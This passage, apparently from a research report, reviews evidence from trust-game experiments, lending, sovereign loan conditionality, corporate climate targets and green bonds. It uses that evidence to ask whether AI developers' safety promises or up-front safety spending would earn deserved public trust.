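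Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation was guilt aversion, people's dislike of falling short of what others expect of them. Suppose a trustee thinks the investor sees a probability *t* that the trustee will roll. Rolling is worth $10 to the investor on average, so taking the $14 disappoints the investor by $10 × *t*. If each dollar of disappointment makes the trustee feel *g* dollars worse, taking the money is worth 14 − 10*gt* to the trustee and rolling is worth 10, so the trustee rolls if *g* × *t* is more than 0.4. When *t* is 50%, only trustees with a *g* above 0.8 roll. If a promise raises *t* to 80%, a *g* above 0.5 is enough.

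The trustees' guesses fitted this account. In every version of the experiment, trustees who rolled thought investors expected more of them than trustees who took the money thought. But Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that the causation could run the other way, because trustees who already intend to roll may assume that investors can predict it.

Vanberg devised an experiment to separate the effect of a person's own promise from that of the expectations it creates. In Jena, Germany, 192 students exchanged messages in pairs, and 79% of the messages contained a promise to roll a die. A computer then chose one member of each pair to decide between taking €14 and rolling. In half the pairs, it also replaced the other member with someone from a different pair. The deciders knew about the swap and could read what their new partners had been promised, but the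 new partners didn't know they had been swapped. Partners who had been promised a roll by someone else therefore had as much reason to expect one as partners who had been promised it by the decider.

Among deciders who had promised, 73% rolled for the person they had promised. When a new partner had been promised by someone else, 54% rolled, hardly more than the 52% who rolled for a new partner with no promise. The deciders believed their partners' hopes were about equally high whether the promise was their own or another person's. They therefore seem to have cared about keeping their own promises and to have given almost no weight to other people's.

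This matters for a company because the people who decide whether to keep its promise may not have made it. Employees could feel more bound by their employer's promise than Vanberg's students felt by a stranger's, but the experiment does not show that they would.

The trustees in the Santa Barbara experiment probably kept their promises because of pressure they put on themselves, rather than because a researcher was watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to remove the pressure of being watched, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

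### Deposits large and small

Participants at Santa Barbara still broke about a fifth of their promises. A deposit like the ones Raub and Keren modelled in *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (1993) might do better. In Bracht and Feltovich's game, a trustee gains 4 points by keeping everything, so a deposit has to be larger than 4 points.

Bracht and Feltovich tested deposits of 3 and 6 points over ten further rounds. Trustees got the deposit back if they split the proceeds or if the investor did not invest, and lost it if they kept everything. A lost deposit disappeared rather than going to the investor. In some sessions trustees chose their deposit from the allowed amounts, and in others the computer set it.

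| Deposit | Set by | Investors who invested | Trustees who then split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None possible | – | 40% | 41% |
| 3, the largest allowed | Trustee | 59% | 39% |
| 3, the largest allowed | Computer | 59% | 43% |
| 3, with 6 also allowed | Trustee | 23% | 3 of 8 |
| 6 | Trustee | 92% | 97% |
| 6 | Computer | 100% | 95% |

Trustees who were allowed to make the large deposit did so 76% of the time. Nearly all investors then trusted them, and nearly all of those trustees honored that trust. It made little difference whether the trustee or the computer had chosen the amount. The design ruled out compensation, and investors could learn nothing about a trustee's intentions from a deposit that the computer imposed. So of the three effects of a hostage that Raub distinguished, binding the trustee mattered most in this experiment.

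The small deposit increased trust without making trustees more trustworthy. When trustees could deposit at most 3 points, the share of investors who invested rose from 40% to 59%, but trustees split no more often than they did without any deposit. Investors got back less than 1.6 points on average for every 2 they invested. They seem to have taken the deposit as a sign of good intentions, even though it was too small to change the trustee's incentives and did not distinguish honest trustees from the rest. A developer could produce the same effect by putting up a bond that is large in dollars but smaller than what it would gain from breaking its commitment.

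Investors corrected some of this with experience. Investment declined over the ten rounds, and where the largest deposit allowed was 3, the rate of splitting fell from about half to zero. But the investors played the same game ten times and saw each result, while the public may get few chances to learn which safety commitments are too small to matter.

Investors also judged a deposit against the alternatives. They invested 59% of the time after a 3-point deposit when that was the maximum, but only 23% of the time when the trustee could have deposited 6. In sessions where the computer imposed either 3 or 6 points, only 32% invested after a 3-point deposit. The trustee had not chosen that deposit, so investors could not have treated it as a signal. A small commitment may therefore look worse simply because a larger one was possible.

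Trust also revived for a while without anyone apologising, paying or promising anything. In the sessions without deposits, no trustee split the proceeds in the fifth round. The experimenters then announced a second part with the same rules, and over 60% of investors invested in its first round before investment declined again. Bracht and Feltovich attributed the recovery to a "restart effect", which other experiments have also found.

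### Guarantees and goodwill

Unlike these deposits, a warranty lets the disappointed party recover something. Bracht and Feltovich describe an experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which trustees could offer a satisfaction guarantee. An investor who disliked the outcome could undo the investment, leaving both players as if it had never been made. Binding guarantees produced the most investment and the largest returns, whether trustees had to offer them or chose to.

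Andreoni also let some trustees offer a guarantee that they could refuse to honour. Investment and returns were both higher after this empty guarantee than in the plain trust game, as they were after the written promises at Santa Barbara. Both were lowest when trustees could have offered a guarantee but chose not to. In such a setting, a developer that said nothing about safety would probably earn less trust than one that made an unenforceable promise, which may be one reason so many companies make such promises.

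Binding arrangements can weaken people's willingness to cooperate voluntarily, an effect researchers call crowding out. A review of collective action experiments by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000), summarised by Bracht and Feltovich, found that people left to themselves cooperate more than self-interest predicts, but behave much as it predicts when someone adds rules to make them cooperate. A weak rule can therefore remove people's goodwill without giving them enough reason to behave well, though a strong one may still secure good behaviour.

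An experiment by Houser and colleagues (2004) showed this pattern with penalties. Investors named the amount they wanted back and could threaten to punish the trustee for returning less. Without a threat, trustees typically returned something, though less than the investor asked. With a severe threat, they returned what the investor asked and no more. With a mild threat, they often returned nothing. The same happened when the computer made the threats at random, so resentment of the investor probably doesn't explain it.

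Bracht and Feltovich looked for crowding out in their own data and found little. With weak arrangements, 38% of investors invested and 36% of trustees split, compared with 40% and 41% when no deposit was possible. They also cite Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger (2004), who found no crowding out and concluded that formal contracts can sometimes strengthen informal norms. Crowding out is therefore a real risk, but it is a much better reason to avoid weak penalties than to avoid enforceable commitments in general.

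A strong incentive to cooperate can keep people from learning whom to trust. With 6 points at stake, nearly every trustee split the proceeds, so investors could not tell who would have split without the deposit. If the deposit ended, investors would have little basis for deciding whom to trust. The public could be in the same position if a strictly enforced safety rule lapsed.

### Gifts and sunk costs

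Money already spent on safety resembles a gift more than a deposit, because a trustee who behaves well gets a deposit back but not a gift. *Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts* (Danese and Mittone, 2022) reports that traders in many societies with weak courts opened their dealings by handing over a small object. In old Germanic law, a glove or a coin was enough.

Danese and Mittone reproduced this custom with 120 students at the University of Trento, in Italy. In each of 20 rounds, an investor had €10 in points and could pass any amount to a trustee. The experimenters doubled it, and the trustee could return as much or as little as they liked. In some groups, the trustee could first send the investor a token such as an eraser, a pencil sharpener or a Monopoly banknote. (The students saw pictures during the game and took the real objects home afterwards.)

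Among strangers, investors passed significantly more points when the trustee had sent a token, but sending one did not predict how much the trustee would return. In about a third of cases among strangers, the trustee sent the token to attract money and did not then deserve it. The small deposit had misled investors in the same way.

Danese and Mittone also tried to make one token a more convincing pledge by having some groups vote for an object and showing everyone the results. Students then sent the favoured object less often, but it persuaded investors no better than the other objects did.

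The tokens were cheap, so a large gift might still separate honest trustees from dishonest ones. Each version of the experiment had only 20 students, too few to rule out a modest link between giving and honesty.

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) tested sunk costs in games about making and resisting threats. Quek randomly gave some players a stronger motive to fight, and those players were more likely to pay a sunk cost along with the threat, so the payment was evidence of that motive. But the players facing the threat were no more likely to give way when the sender had paid, even though senders had expected the payment to work.

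These results suggest that the commitments that earn trust can differ from those that deserve it. Investors in Trento responded to a gift even though they could learn nothing about the giver from it, while players in Quek's games ignored a payment that was evidence about the player who made it. People may respond more warmly to receiving an object than to learning that a stranger has burned money. Safety spending seems closer to the payment in this respect, since most people never see what it buys.

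### Sunk costs against tied hands

A larger experiment compared how observers judge sunk costs, tied hands, instalment costs and reducible costs. Quek asked 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017, to read about Country X, which threatens Country Z with war over territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

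| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost | Gain from none to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: X has paid and cannot recover it | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied hands: X pays only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Instalment: X will pay over time whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 (not significant) |
| Reducible: X has paid and recovers it by following through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

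The gain for sunk costs is 0.39 points larger than the gain for tied hands, which suggests that paying in advance persuades people more than accepting a future penalty. This is the closest these experiments come to a direct answer on whether resources earn more trust than promises, but it is weak evidence. Given the statistical uncertainty in the tied-hands result alone, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

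The ratings at zero cost are a bigger problem. When every cost is zero, the four descriptions are equivalent, so they should have received about the same rating. But people rated the zero-cost threat at 4.45 when the description mentioned a penalty for backing down and at 3.42 when it mentioned money already paid. That difference is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost, and it probably comes from the wording. Mentioning what X would pay "if X does NOT fulfill its threat" may have made X sound committed even when the penalty was zero.

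The result for reducible costs, which are in effect deposits, needs the same caution. Their gain of 1.84 is by far the largest in the experiment, but their high-cost rating of 4.95 is almost the same as the 4.91 for tied hands. This similarity makes sense because, once Z has refused to withdraw, X is 10 better off carrying out its threat in both cases. The gain is larger almost entirely because the rating at no cost is lower, so the deposit may not be more persuasive than an equal penalty.

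Low costs added nothing to a threat's credibility unless they were reducible, a result that does not depend on comparing different wordings. For the other three kinds of cost, the average rating was slightly, but not significantly, lower at a cost of 2 than at zero. Quek suggested that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. This would also explain why players in the earlier games ignored sunk costs, which were also set at 2 on a ten-point scale. A modest safety budget could therefore fail to impress people who know that the company could have spent much more.

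Instalment costs had the weakest effect, and even high ones did not raise credibility significantly above the no-cost level. People may discount future payments or doubt that the sender will make them all. A developer that promises to spend a share of its compute on safety over several years is offering this kind of signal, so it might earn more trust by putting some of the money beyond its own reach at the start.

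Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested sunk costs and tied hands in a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both kinds of signal affected how resolved politicians and members of the public thought a country was. Politicians varied in how credible they found the signals, depending on their views on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. Regulators with different attitudes to the AI industry might likewise interpret the same safety budget differently.

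### From the laboratory to a company

None of these experiments involved a technology company or a real safety measure. The ones on sunk costs and tied hands were about threats of war, which show resolve to fight, while a developer has to convince people that it will hold back. An observer could reasonably believe that a company has the money and determination to do something difficult, and still doubt that it will give up a profitable product.

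The sums were also small. A trustee at Santa Barbara gained $4 by breaking a promise. Larger stakes do not seem to change results much in the basic trust game. Bracht and Feltovich cite versions played for half a day's wages in Zimbabwe, and others for two weeks' income, with broadly similar results. But those games tested trust without promises or deposits, and two weeks' income is trivial compared with what a leading AI developer could gain by releasing a model early. Many people who would give up $4 to keep their word might break it for a fortune, especially if they could tell themselves that shareholders or national security required it.

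Enforcement was easier in the deposit experiment than it would be in practice. The software detected every breach and took the deposit immediately. If it had detected only half the breaches, the expected penalty from a 6-point deposit would have been 3 points, the same as from the small deposit that failed. An outside body policing AI developers would have to detect breaches that the developers had a strong incentive to hide, and then win any dispute over whether they were breaches.

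Games between two people also leave out much of how a company makes decisions. A trustee in the laboratory makes a promise to one person and personally decides whether to keep it. In a company, lawyers may word the promise, executives may announce it and a board may decide later whether to honour it. Responsibility is spread among them, so the guilt or sense of obligation that led the students to keep their promises may be much weaker.

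However, most of these games were between strangers who would not knowingly meet again, whereas AI developers deal with the same governments and customers for years. When Danese and Mittone kept students in the same pairs for all 20 rounds, the students reached similar levels of trust and trustworthiness with or without tokens. Repeated dealings affected behaviour more than gifts did. A developer's conduct over several years may likewise matter more than any single payment or promise, if outsiders can see enough of it to judge.

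## What lending shows about pledged assets and promises

A lender hands over money now in return for a promise to repay it over months or years, and the borrower may later be unable or unwilling to do so. Lenders have long had to decide how far to rely on such promises, and they lose money when they judge badly.

Lenders can protect themselves in several ways. They check an applicant's income, debts, reason for borrowing and credit history, the record of whether the applicant has repaid earlier debts. They may ask for collateral, an asset the lender takes if the borrower does not repay, or for a down payment, the share of a purchase that the borrower pays with its own money. They can also attach conditions to the loan, and stop paying out or demand the money back if the borrower breaks them.

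None of these is enough alone. A credit score covers the past, and *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) describes research showing that scores leave out things like a borrower's health and time in their job. The paper also cites a 2010 study by Agarwal and Hauswald, in which involving a loan officer reduced defaults. The officers screened applicants better, and borrowers felt more committed to someone they had dealt with in person. Vanberg's students likewise kept their word more often to the person they had given it to.

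### How collateral changes the price of a loan

Suppose a lender who wants only to break even lends 100 to a borrower with a 10% chance of defaulting. If the lender recovers nothing after a default, repayment in the other 90% of cases must cover the whole loan. The interest rate *r* must satisfy 0.9 × 100 × (1 + *r*) = 100, which gives 11.1%. If the borrower pledges an asset that the lender could sell for 80 after a default, the equation becomes 0.9 × 100 × (1 + *r*) + 0.1 × 80 = 100, and the break-even rate falls to 2.2%.

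The borrower is just as likely to default in the second case, but the rate is lower because the lender would lose less. A lender with good collateral needs less trust in the borrower, so a low rate on a secured loan is poor evidence that the lender trusts them.

Collateral can also improve the borrower's conduct, because a borrower who defaults can lose the pledged house or factory. If the pledge cut the chance of default from 10% to 5%, the break-even rate would fall further, to about 1.1%. Someone who saw only the interest rate could not tell how much of the reduction came from better conduct and how much from the lender's protection against loss.

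A down payment works a little differently, because the lender never holds the money. Suppose a buyer pays 20 towards a house that costs 100 and borrows the other 80. If the price falls to 90, the house is still worth 10 more than the buyer owes, so the buyer has a good reason to keep paying. A buyer who had borrowed the full 100 would owe more than the house was worth, and might do better to give up the house if the lender could not pursue them for the rest.

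If the price falls to 70, the first buyer's 20 is gone too. The down payment may have shown the lender that the buyer could save, but it is now a sunk cost and no longer gives the buyer a financial reason to keep repaying the loan.

### Who pledges collateral

Economists have two explanations for why some borrowers pledge assets and others do not, and they imply opposite things about what a pledge reveals.

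In the first explanation, safe borrowers pledge assets to show that they are safe. The standard reference is Bester (1985), *Screening vs. Rationing in Credit Markets with Imperfect Information*. Clemenz (1986), *Screening vs. Rationing*, quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which competing banks offer contracts with different mixes of collateral and interest, and borrowers sort themselves by the contract they choose.

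Suppose a bank can't tell safe applicants, who have a 10% chance of default, from risky ones, who have a 30% chance. Without collateral, it would break even by charging the safe ones 11.1% interest and the risky ones 42.9%. If the two kinds are equally common and the bank charges everyone the same rate, it needs 25% to break even, so the safe borrowers pay for the risky ones' defaults.

Now suppose the bank offers a choice between an unsecured loan at 42.9% interest and one at 2.2% secured on the borrower's house. The borrower values the house at 100, but the bank could sell it for only 80.

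| Borrower | Expected cost of the unsecured loan | Expected cost of the secured loan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (10% chance of default) | 128.6 | 102.0 | Secured |
| Risky (30% chance of default) | 100.0 | 101.6 | Unsecured |

The risky borrower avoids the secured loan because taking it would mean a 30% chance of losing the house. The bank breaks even on both loans and learns which borrower is which. But if borrowers valued the house at only 80, the secured loan would cost the risky borrower 95.6 on average, so it would choose that loan too, and the bank would lose money on it. As with the deposits in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, a pledge has to be large enough to deter the people it is meant to exclude.

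*Moral hazard and credit screening* (Capra and colleagues, 2009) tested Bester's idea in a laboratory and found that suitable combinations of collateral and interest separated borrowers by risk. The lender still needs a reason to offer borrowers that choice. In the model in *Collateral and Rationing* (Besanko and Thakor, 1987), collateral helps to sort borrowers when banks compete, but a monopoly bank never uses it.

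In the second explanation, lenders demand collateral from the borrowers they consider risky. The usual reference for this view is a 1990 paper by the economists Allen Berger and Gregory Udell. Once a borrower has the money, it may gamble with it, work less hard or hide its profits, and the threat of losing an asset discourages this. A lender needs this threat less if it already believes the borrower is safe, so under this explanation a pledge is a sign that the lender has doubts.

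The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both can be true in the same market. A bank may demand collateral from every borrower that looks risky, while the safest borrowers in that group offer it most willingly. A researcher can separate the effects only by knowing something about a borrower's risk that the bank didn't know.

*Tests of ex ante versus ex post theories of collateral* (Berger, Frame and Ioannidou, 2011) used a credit registry with information about borrowers' risk that the lender could not see. The second explanation was more important overall, but the first also held for customers who had only a short relationship with the lender and were relatively unknown to it.

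In most lending, then, a pledged asset is no reason to think a borrower safer than one that has pledged nothing. The pledge may well make the borrower behave better, but that borrower may still be riskier than one the bank asked for no collateral. Signalling matters most between strangers, and that is roughly the relationship between most of the public and an AI developer.

### What borrowers' words are worth

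On Prosper.com, an American website where individuals lend to one another, borrowers asked for loans of up to $25,000 without pledging collateral. The site checked their finances and gave each a credit grade, from AA for the safest to HR for the riskiest. Borrowers could also write whatever they liked about themselves, and nobody verified it.

Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia (2011), in *Tell Me a Good Story and I May Lend You Money*, studied 1,493 of these requests from 2006 and 2007. Their assistants recorded whether each borrower claimed to be trustworthy, successful, hardworking, moral, religious or in economic hardship. Borrowers with worse credit grades made more of these claims. Requests with more claims attracted more money and lower interest rates, even after the researchers allowed for credit grade, loan terms and demographics. Two years later, the loans had these outcomes.

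| Claims in the request | Funded loans | Defaulted | Repaid early in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 12.2% | 38.9% |
| One | 261 | 18.4% | 33.0% |
| Two | 215 | 24.2% | 31.2% |
| Three | 110 | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Four or more | 52 | 28.8% | 19.2% |

The default rate more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but this overstates how well the claims themselves predict default. Borrowers with poor credit made more claims and were more likely to default anyway. Once the researchers adjusted for credit and other differences, the link between claims and poor repayment was only borderline statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that lenders rewarded claims that gave them no good reason to expect repayment.

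Lenders also responded to what borrowers said about themselves. Requests in which borrowers called themselves trustworthy drew bids averaging 121% of the amount they wanted, compared with 82% for the rest. These borrowers were more likely to repay early than on time, but Herzenstein and colleagues did not find that they defaulted less. Claiming to be successful also attracted money but was unrelated to repayment. Borrowers who called themselves moral repaid more reliably, but lenders did not favor them.

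Lenders gave far more weight to checked records than to borrowers' descriptions of themselves. In the model of how much funding a request attracted, the effect of an AA grade rather than HR was about twelve times that of a claim to be trustworthy. A story could still help at the margin. Lenders responded well when borrowers explained a past problem and either acknowledged or denied responsibility for it (Sonenshein, Herzenstein and Dholakia, 2011, *How accounts shape lending decisions through fostering perceived trustworthiness*).

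Netzer and colleagues later examined the wording of requests for 19,446 Prosper loans from 2007 and 2008, about a third of which ended in default. Borrowers who defaulted had written more about God, family and hardship, asked for help more often and focused on the near future. The word "reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear in requests for loans that were repaid as in requests for loans that ended in default, while "God" was twice as likely to appear in requests for loans that ended in default.

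The study compares two invented loan applicants who each need $2,000 for a roof. The first mentions hard work, a long marriage and two sons, asks for help, blesses the lender and promises to repay the money. The second describes the leak and mentions paying all bills on time. The first applicant is about eight times as likely to default, according to the study's statistical analysis. The study does not give a separate figure for the promise, so the comparison does not show that promising is itself a bad sign. But a lender could check the second applicant's record of paying bills, whereas the first applicant's appeal is mostly emotional.

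To test how well the text predicted default, Netzer and colleagues trained several models and scored each on the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. The model that used only the text scored 66.7%, the one that used only financial and demographic data scored 70.7%, and the one that used everything scored 72.6%. Adding the text helped most for borrowers with poor credit grades. In a rough calculation, choosing loans with the fuller model would have earned about $57,600 more on $1 million.

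So unverified words can be informative, though less through what borrowers promise than through their pronouns, tenses and choice of subject, which people rarely control. The borrowers' style resembled that of liars in other research, but Netzer and colleagues did not conclude that they were lying. Many may have sincerely expected to repay, though a sincere borrower who turns out to be unable to repay costs the lender just as much as a dishonest one.

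Lenders noticed some of these traces. Words associated with default also tended to be associated with rejection, but the correlation was a modest 0.35. Lenders should have been more suspicious of some phrases, such as "god bless" and "payday loan".

Borrowers can now have an AI model write their loan requests. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026) explores the consequences by rewriting old Prosper requests with ChatGPT, and predicts a mixed effect on online lending. If the software replaces a borrower's pronouns and tenses, lenders lose whatever those revealed. Lawyers and press officers usually vet a company's public statements, so the style of those statements probably reveals less than a Prosper borrower's did.

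### Loans to governments

Lenders usually can't seize a government's assets, so the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank rely heavily on loan conditions. The Overseas Development Institute (1997), a British think tank, described this practice, known as conditionality, as an exchange of money for policy action. A government might agree to cut its budget deficit, open its markets to imports or sell a state company.

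The lender can ask for the reform before or after it pays. A prior action is a step the government must complete before it receives the money. Other conditions fall due later, and the lender is supposed to withhold the next instalment, or tranche, if the government has not met them. A 2002 IMF paper lists prior actions among the IMF's tools, along with performance criteria, which are targets tied to later payments, and regular programme reviews. This choice is the closest parallel in lending to the choice between committing resources up front and promising to act later.

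When a lender requires prior actions, it can see that the government has acted, and the government has faced angry voters or unions before it receives any money. But a government with no interest in reform may take the first step just to get the loan. In a 1998 draft of their study of World Bank lending, Dollar and Svensson cited the economist Paul Collier's argument that African governments almost never declined money offered for reforms, even when they had little intention of sustaining them. As with safety spending, a step doesn't distinguish the committed from the uncommitted if the reward far outweighs the sacrifice.

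The published version, *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000), covered 220 reform programmes that the World Bank supported between 1980 and 1995. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the Bank's board rather than its management, judged that 36% had failed. The evaluators asked whether real reform had taken place, since a government can meet many minor conditions without changing much. Dollar and Svensson had nearly complete data for 182 of the programmes.

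| | Successful programmes | Failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 117 | 65 |
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |
| Weeks of Bank staff time on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of Bank staff time on supervision | 69 | 101 |

Successful and failed programmes had almost the same number of conditions and the same amount of money, but their governments differed much more. In Dollar and Svensson's model, a recently elected government had about a 95% chance of success, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years. Political facts alone classified 75% of the programmes correctly, a modest improvement on the roughly 64% that would come from predicting success every time.

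Programmes that received more supervision from the Bank were less likely to succeed, but Dollar and Svensson suspected that this was because the Bank sent staff to programmes already in trouble. To check, they used facts such as a country's region and population, which influenced how much staff time it received but did not directly affect whether its programme succeeded. After this correction, neither preparation nor supervision had any detectable effect on success. They concluded that lenders should look for governments that already want to reform, because extra conditions and staff do not make a government want to reform.

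Dollar and Svensson set out to examine the World Bank's choices, including the timing of conditions, and reported no evidence that any of them affected success. But their tables contain no separate estimate for prior actions, so the study is weak evidence against using them.

Comparing programmes with and without prior actions could not settle the matter either, because lenders have most reason to demand prior actions from governments they doubt. Suppose such governments succeed 50% of the time without prior actions and 60% with them, while governments the lender trusts succeed 80% of the time without any. Programmes with prior actions would then succeed less often, 60% against 80%, even though the prior actions helped. Collateral raises the same problem, since a bank's riskiest customers may be those who pledged the most.

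Research on the IMF produced findings similar to the World Bank study's. Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues (2001), in *What Determines the Success or Failure of Fund-Supported Programs?*, found that neither the IMF's own effort nor the structure of its conditions materially affected a programme's prospects. Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues (2003) concluded in a later version of that work, *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?*, that implementation depended mainly on politics inside the borrowing country. Both findings come from one team and concern conditions in general. They don't show whether a reform completed in advance is worth more than one promised for later.

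The IMF's evaluation office was also sceptical in 2003. It reported that political commitment often mattered much more than the number or design of conditions, and that the IMF did not always fit prior actions well into the rest of a programme. The IMF has still kept using prior actions, and a 2024 background paper from the same office charts them in programmes from 2002 to 2022.

Evidence about promises is clearer, because lenders often failed to enforce them. Dollar and Svensson noted that almost all adjustment loans were paid out in full, even when governments had not met the conditions. Zambia received four such loans in the 1980s, worth $212 million in total. The Bank's evaluators rated three of the four programmes as failures, yet the Bank cancelled less than 2% of the money. The IMF's evaluators similarly found that governments could often keep access to funds by meeting only some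 of the conditions.

The lenders also had reasons to pay. Dollar and Svensson quote a former chief economist of Sweden's aid agency, who wrote that donors and recipients were rewarded for moving large sums, and that most of the people responsible would have changed jobs before anyone evaluated the results. Their 1998 draft also cites research by Mosley and colleagues on another motive: a new loan could help a country avoid defaulting on its old ones, including those it owed to the Bank. Time inconsistency can therefore affect the lender who is supposed to punish a broken promise as well as the government that made it. The threat to withhold money is useful when the loan begins, but by the time the government breaks its promise, the lender may prefer to pay.

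This also hurts governments that intend to keep their promises. Dollar and Svensson thought the best argument for conditional loans was that they let sincere reformers commit to reform, much as joining the World Trade Organization commits a country to open trade. A reformer might want to do this to convince private investors that its policies will last. But if over a third of programmes fail and the money usually arrives anyway, investors learn little from a government signing up. Dollar and Svensson could not test whether the loans ever worked as a commitment, because that would require comparing reforms supported by loans with reforms that had no such support.

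Prior actions avoid part of the enforcement problem because the lender only has to wait until the reform is complete before paying, and does not have to punish anyone. The lender can still lose patience and pay early, and a government can undo some reforms once it has the money. A new cabinet can quickly restore a fuel subsidy, for example, though the sale of a state company is hard to reverse.

Lenders have looked for ways to keep some money at stake for longer. The IMF's 2002 paper discusses floating tranches, instalments that the lender pays when the borrower completes a reform rather than on a fixed date. It also considers proposals to pay for results, such as a lower deficit, instead of specified actions. A government then gains nothing from an empty reform, but one that reforms in good faith can lose the money because export prices fell.

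## Pledges and advance funding in other industries

A lender learns whether it got its money back, but few people may ever find out whether a company kept a public promise to pollute less by some future year. Researchers have studied both such promises and arrangements in which companies put up money first. They usually measure companies' conduct or investors' reactions, and seldom ask the public whom it trusts.

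### Climate targets that expired in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. The data came from CDP, which collects companies' own reports on their emissions. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

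| Outcome | Companies | Share | Announced the outcome in a press release | Received press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target counted as having disappeared if the company still reported to CDP but stopped mentioning the target before the final results were due, without having met it. Finnair's 2020 target, for example, was missing from the airline's financial statements in 2020, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

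Some companies dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. But among the disappeared targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from reported emissions, 63% would have been failures. If that share held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 28% of the full sample missed their targets, over three times the share that reported a miss. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

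Jiang and colleagues tested whether companies were punished for missing their targets by comparing them with companies that met theirs, before and after the results came out. They found no significant difference in share prices, environmental proposals from shareholders, the tone of environmental news or environmental ratings, except that one rating agency gave lower scores to companies that missed unambitious targets. Most of these comparisons ended in 2021, only months after the results appeared, and only 88 companies had openly missed their targets, so the study could have failed to detect small or slow penalties.

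When companies announced their targets, however, news sentiment and the scores from both rating agencies had improved significantly, though share prices did not respond. Journalists and raters therefore gave companies credit for the promise and did not withdraw it when the promise failed, so the expected penalty in the earlier calculation was close to zero.

The few companies that were penalized had been open about missing their targets. Only FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear received press coverage for it, and all three had acknowledged the failure in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases prove little about share prices, but they show why a company might prefer to drop a target quietly, and an AI developer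 that has missed a safety commitment has the same reason to do so.

More scrutiny does not always keep companies committed to their targets. Targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggested that companies under pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. But targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions received more news coverage.

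The companies in the study had chosen to set targets, and they were larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP, so Jiang and colleagues compared them only with one another. That is a reasonable way to test whether missing a target has consequences, but it cannot show whether setting one changes what a company does. Most companies met their targets despite the lack of penalties, perhaps because they took the promise seriously or had promised what they already expected to do. Companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records, which would make sense if they had noticed that missing a target brought no penalty.

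### Green bonds

A company that issues a green bond borrows money and commits it to environmental projects. Apple raised $1 billion this way in 2017 for renewable energy and energy efficiency. Green bonds resemble advance funding for AI safety because the company fixes the amount and its purpose at the start. But the company keeps whatever it builds, may profit from it, and may have planned to build it anyway.

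Many green bond issuers pay an independent certifier to check the projects before the sale and to confirm afterwards that the money reached them. When critics said a €500 million bond from the Spanish oil company Repsol was not properly green, green bond indices excluded it and Repsol's shares fell by about 1% in a day.

*Corporate green bonds* (Flammer, 2021) examined how shareholders reacted to 384 announcements of green bonds by listed companies between 2013 and 2018. For each company, Flammer used 200 earlier trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. Between five trading days before the announcement and ten days after it, returns were 0.49% higher than this estimate implied. Ordinary bond issues usually produce no significant reaction.

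The gain was 0.71% for certified bonds and a statistically insignificant 0.27% for uncertified ones. Companies issuing their first green bond gained 0.80%, compared with an insignificant 0.25% for repeat issuers. Both patterns fit signalling theory, since certification costs money and investors learn less from a second bond than from the first. However, Flammer cautioned that the differences between these groups were not statistically significant.

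Cheaper borrowing does not seem to explain the gain. Flammer matched 152 green bonds with similar ordinary bonds from the same companies, and the average yields were almost identical, at 3.65% and 3.67%. Shareholders apparently valued what they learned about the company from the bond.

To see what the issuers did next, Flammer matched each one with a company in the same country and industry that had issued only ordinary bonds. The matched companies had similar size, profits, debts and environmental ratings, and similar recent trends in all of these. She then compared how the two groups changed over time, which removes constant differences between them. Two or more years after the issue, the green bond companies' environmental ratings had risen by about 7 points relative to the others, from an average of 80. Their carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by 13 tons per $1 million of assets, or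 about 13%.

Emissions per dollar of assets can also fall because a company's assets grow, so total emissions may not have fallen by as much. Almost all of the improvement came from companies with certified bonds, whose emissions fell by about 14 tons per $1 million of assets, compared with an insignificant 2 tons for companies with uncertified bonds. Buyers of an uncertified bond had little evidence that its issuer would become cleaner.

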